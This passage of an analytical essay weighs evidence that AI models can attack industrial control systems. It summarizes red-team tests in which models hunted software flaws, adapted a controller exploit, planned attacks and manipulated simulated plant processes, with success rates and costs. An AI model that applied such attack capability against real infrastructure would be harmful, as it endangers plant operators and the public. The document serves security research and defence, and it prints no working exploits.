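Dragos has also joined Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program, and used the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview to search its own products for unknown flaws, as an attacker would. Jon Lavender, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Dragos Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that most AI-assisted searches of this kind had targeted office IT. Dragos's software sits inside industrial control networks, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way in.

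Dragos engineer Garrett Bladow describes the results in the company's *Refuted by Default*. The largest search covered 63 code repositories in three days, used about 6,900 AI agents and produced 2,094 candidate flaws. Other agents assigned to disprove the candidates rejected about 79 percent of them. The system then combined flaws into ten possible attack chains and tried them on a running copy of the product. Five worked fully, four worked partly and one failed. The search had rated eight of the ten critical, but only two kept that rating after the tests. Dragos says it has fixed every flaw it identified.

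These results show that a model can find real routes through industrial security software, but the tests did not involve manipulating a physical process. One failed run supports the skeptics' emphasis on testing. It used 748 agents and confirmed no flaws because the test account could not reach the code that Dragos wanted to examine. After engineers corrected the setup, a second run confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical, using about a twentieth of the computing work. An attacker also needs a faithful copy of the target, which is far easier to get for a commercial software product than for a refinery.

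Bladow argues that defenders have the advantage when both sides use the same model, because Dragos has its own source code and design documents while an attacker has to infer them. That holds for a vendor that finds and fixes flaws in its own products, but the advantage is much smaller for a plant that runs fifteen-year-old controllers and must wait for an outage to install an update. Bladow still expects attackers with AI to target critical infrastructure "whether or not defenders modernize".

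### The Five Critical Controls and Dragos's commercial interest

AI has barely changed Dragos's advice. After Monterrey, the company again recommended the SANS Five Critical Controls: an incident response plan for control systems, a defensible network architecture, monitoring of the control network, secure remote access, and a program that deals with the riskiest vulnerabilities first. This makes sense if AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, as it did at Monterrey.

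Dragos emphasizes monitoring and argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective. Monterrey is an odd case for that argument, because the only defense known to have held was a login, a preventive measure. Lee has better evidence from the review, which found that organizations with comprehensive OT visibility contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. He said this proved that better detection leads to a better response. But organizations that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have more staff and better-separated networks, so monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

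Dragos itself sells monitoring, and its marketing can be more alarming than its research. One promotional page calls Monterrey the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", although the company's analysts found no sign that the intruder got into that environment. In September 2026 Dragos bought two more security companies, runZero and NetRise, to expand its platform, which gives it more to sell to worried plant owners (Dragos, 2026).

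Dragos may benefit commercially from reassurance too. When it introduced its own AI product, EmberAI, it quoted Lee as saying that OT expertise as deep as the company's was "hard to reproduce". If general-purpose models could reproduce it, attacks would be easier and customers would have less reason to buy EmberAI. Dragos's general claims about AI deserve less trust than its specific findings, particularly inconvenient ones such as the failed login at Monterrey and the flaws in its own software.

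## The case that AI removes the barriers, and the tests of it

Critics of the three-barrier argument mostly accept that access, process knowledge and site-specific engineering used to hold attackers back. They think AI is now weakening those barriers as well as the coding barrier. Several of them made that case to the trade publication CRN in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026).

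Harry Thomas, chief technology officer of the OT security company Frenos, argued that AI gives hackers knowledge they might once have had to get from an engineer who understood the system. Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consulting firm Accenture, said that "even someone that doesn't know anything about OT" could now do very dangerous things in a plant with a model as a guide.

The same help would make stolen plant data more useful. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin as saying that AI agents can already scout a network and analyze large volumes of data without necessarily setting off alerts. If he is right, a group that has copied a pipeline's configuration files and alarm data needs fewer engineers to interpret them.

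Victor Wieczorek, who runs offensive security at GuidePoint Security, argued that AI has made it cheap to write attack code for rare industrial systems. There may be only a dozen examples of some systems in the world, so attackers once had little reason to spend months on code that wouldn't work anywhere else. Now, he said, it takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". If custom code costs that little, the differences between plants no longer protect them.

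Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former branch chief at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Alspach that many OT attacks require nothing novel, and that AI lets attackers carry out "run-of-the-mill attacks" faster and in greater numbers. His argument doesn't require AI to master engineering. It is the hardest version of the case for Lee to answer, because Lee also predicts more incidents. They could still disagree about whether many ordinary attacks add up to a catastrophe.

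### What the critics sell and lobby for

All of these people work for companies that sell security products or advice. Booz Allen, a large US consulting firm, is another such company. *The Offensive Frontier*, which Booz Allen published in August 2026, stated that a leading model could "independently execute the full cyber kill chain against a real network". That kill chain describes attacks on office networks, so completing it roughly corresponds to stage 1 of the industrial model.

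According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen wants enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. Alongside the report, it introduced a product that plants false signals in a network to mislead an attacker's AI. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 assessments of industrial sites, and such deadlines would presumably increase demand for that service.

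The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition lobbies American policymakers. Its November report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations, including stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old equipment that nobody can update, and more money for poorly funded operators. The IT Nerd (2026) summarizes the report in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

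Dragos also has commercial interests, so these conflicts of interest don't favor either side. The two camps also do business together. Sabin's list of recent efforts to help utilities includes a foundation that Accenture launched with Dragos and the SANS Institute. The tests deserve more weight than the predictions, although security companies also ran several of the tests.

### Fitting an attack to a particular target

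The security company Forescout tried using Claude for one part of site-specific engineering, adapting an existing exploit for one model of WAGO controller to a similar model. The exploit let Forescout's researchers run their own code on the first controller without logging in. They gave Claude the working exploit, the second controller's firmware and a physical unit to test on. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on September 1 that water utilities use such controllers.

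Claude crashed the second controller, but taking control of it was much harder. It followed false leads and decompiled irrelevant code, and several sessions ran out of context. The researchers switched to a stronger Claude model, showed it where the flaw was and helped it analyze particular functions. Claude then worked out why the injected code kept disappearing before it could run. Within 12 minutes of getting a harmless test to work, it wrote two more programs that made the controller send messages over the network.

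This last stage cost $535.74 and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. These figures exclude the researchers' pay and the earlier work of confirming the flaw. Even so, both are more than 170 times Wieczorek's three dollars and three minutes. The money would hardly deter a serious attacker, but an expert like the one who kept correcting Claude is much harder to find. Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply alone.

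The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that they could control the device remotely. One of Claude's trial programs overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller. A skeptic can fairly point out that an attacker who makes this mistake inside a plant loses the foothold and alerts the engineers. But an attacker who only wants disruption may not mind, since the plant would have to replace the controller.

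The test also covers only part of the third barrier. An attacker who adapts an exploit to another model of controller can reuse it wherever that model is installed. But that work doesn't show the attacker what the controller does at a given plant, how the engineers have set it up or which other equipment would respond. The controller that Claude destroyed in the test wasn't attached to a physical process.

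Frenos, Thomas's company, instead tested how well models could plan attacks. Sabin drew on its research in an October 21 Axios article, reporting that the most advanced models could draw up attacks on power and water systems "with alarming success rates". The researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to achieve particular objectives. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models attempted a complete attack plan.

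Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, reached 36.2 percent, and the best American one 5.2 percent. The gap between the top models and the open-weight ones matters because a company can cut off an attacker's access to a model it hosts, but nobody can recall one that has been downloaded. Thomas said his team had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores.

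This test comes closest to showing whether a model can interpret stolen plant data, and the top scores are high. But nobody carried out the plans, so they might have failed on the details of a real plant, as ZionSiphon did. The models in the Frenos test also started with information about the target, which a real attacker has to steal first. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

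### Turning access into a physical effect

Academic researchers have tested process knowledge more directly. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of four industrial processes. One was a single tank much like the one in the water plant described earlier. The others were a heater, a vessel in which both level and temperature mattered, and a set of four connected tanks.

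An AI agent started each run with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It could see some readings from the process. It did not know which protocol the controller used, what program it was running or which of its stored values affected the process, and it had an hour and 100 actions to find out. To succeed, it had to hold the process in a hazardous state for 30 seconds. The result came from a separate record of the simulation, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

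Five models each tried every combination of controller and process three times, for 240 runs in all. They succeeded in 75, or 31.3 percent.

| Point reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value in the controller | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
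| Held the full hazardous state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The runs failed mainly at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never read anything from the controller, nearly always because it could not work out the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi interface. In another 62, it changed a value that mattered but could not achieve the goal, which is the kind of failure the skeptics would expect. With the heater, for example, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C while protective logic forced cooling above 135°C. The four tanks were even harder, because the agent had to keep one very full while keeping another about half full. Only 11 of the 33 runs that reached the relevant tank controls succeeded.

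The averages combine very different results. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and at least once with every combination of controller and process. The other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 runs. In 40 runs, GPT 5.5 changed a value that the process depended on, and it reached the goal in 38 of those, or 95 percent. The other four models together made such a change in 97 runs and reached the goal in 37 of them, or 38 percent. In these simulations, process knowledge was therefore a serious barrier for the weaker models but hardly one for the strongest. Even the most alarming row of the earlier worked example used only 0.3 for this step.

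Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can see more of the process. They repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, leaving out the single tank, and gave the agents additional physical measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent behavior. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the share reaching the goal rose from 44.2 to 64.0 percent. The agents were no better at getting into the controllers, so the extra information seems to have helped them manipulate the physical process.

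The result makes the mapping of control loops by groups such as KAMACITE and VOLTZITE look more dangerous. But the evidence is indirect, because the agents received live readings, while intruders often take files that describe the plant at a single moment.

Another experiment in the same paper gives the skeptics some support. A simpler interface brought more agents to the process but did not improve their chances of reaching the goal once there. When all four processes ran behind one simple, common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, but only half reached the goal. On the physical controllers, 54.7 percent of the runs that changed a relevant value reached the goal.

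Lee and his colleagues would probably object most to how the agents learned, which was by trying one change, watching the response and trying another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent can now learn as it goes what an attacker once had to know about the target in advance. No operators responded in *PLCBench*, but in a working plant the agent would be experimenting on live equipment in front of them, much as the TRISIS attackers appear to have done before the shutdowns exposed them.

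The hazardous states were also well short of a disaster. In the single-tank test, the agent had to keep the level above 85 percent but below 90 percent, the point at which the recovery logic took over. A real tank could probably stay that full for half a minute without hurting anyone. The researchers did not model equipment damage or plant-wide effects. Each process had one controller and no independent safety system like those at refineries.

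### Reaching the control network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests attacks on industrial control systems in a simulated network called Cooling Tower. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step scenario that GPT-5.5 also failed to complete. Both models got stuck in the office-IT part, before reaching the control system, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean Mythos was bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

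Getting to the controls was the hard part in this test, so the failures don't show whether the models could have used them. The result fits poorly with the old joke about the security tester who has full access and can't make the lights blink, which treats access as the easier part.

AISI then reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, including Cooling Tower. The skeptics can no longer cite the industrial range as something AI cannot do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

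All of these exercises are easier than attacking a well-defended plant. AISI acknowledged in an earlier account that its attack scenarios started with the intruder already on the network, and that the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Those conditions leave out much of what an attacker would face at a bank, but they may be fairly realistic for a small water utility with no monitoring, since few OT networks are monitored.

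Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios when Booz Allen tested them in its isolated OT laboratory in October. They adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case they went from a compromised system at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

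The 16 minutes cover the crossing from the edge of the network to the controls, but not the initial break-in or the choice and study of a target. The crossing is still an important part of the access barrier. Dragos itself found poor separation between IT and OT in most of its assessments, which suggests that many plants would not slow an agent down much.

By moving equipment, the models showed they could use their access, which goes beyond what happened at Monterrey. Damaging the equipment may also require pushing it past limits that engineers have built in. The test's relevance to a real attack depends heavily on whether anyone was trying to stop the models and whether a separate safety system could override their commands. The models also scored perfectly in all eight scenarios, so the test was too easy to find their limits.

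### Attacks outside the laboratory

Exposed controllers have already led to physical effects in the United States. Forescout says recent attacks on internet-facing PLCs at water and wastewater facilities disrupted operations and didn't require sophisticated exploits. Forescout doesn't attribute the attacks to AI. The August advisory from CISA and other agencies mentions AI-generated scripts, but only for reconnaissance and preparation.

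In its November report, the OT Cybersecurity Coalition used CISA's warnings to argue that AI is accelerating the threat. The IT Nerd notes that the report listed familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices connected directly to the internet. This suggests that attackers are using AI to find weaknesses that already existed, which both skeptics and McConnell can readily accept.

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). These campaigns may not have reached any control systems, because a critical sector includes an energy company's billing office as well as its turbines.

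Findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also support the skeptics. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as intruders combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

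Industrial plants often can't follow that advice. John Strand, who owns the security testing firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations were excellent and that the industry had needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He said some old control systems cannot be replaced easily or even isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

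The coalition's report also cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Lee was relying partly on manual operation when he predicted in 2017 that outages would last a week at most. Two days of manual operation would cover a short outage but not a week-long one.
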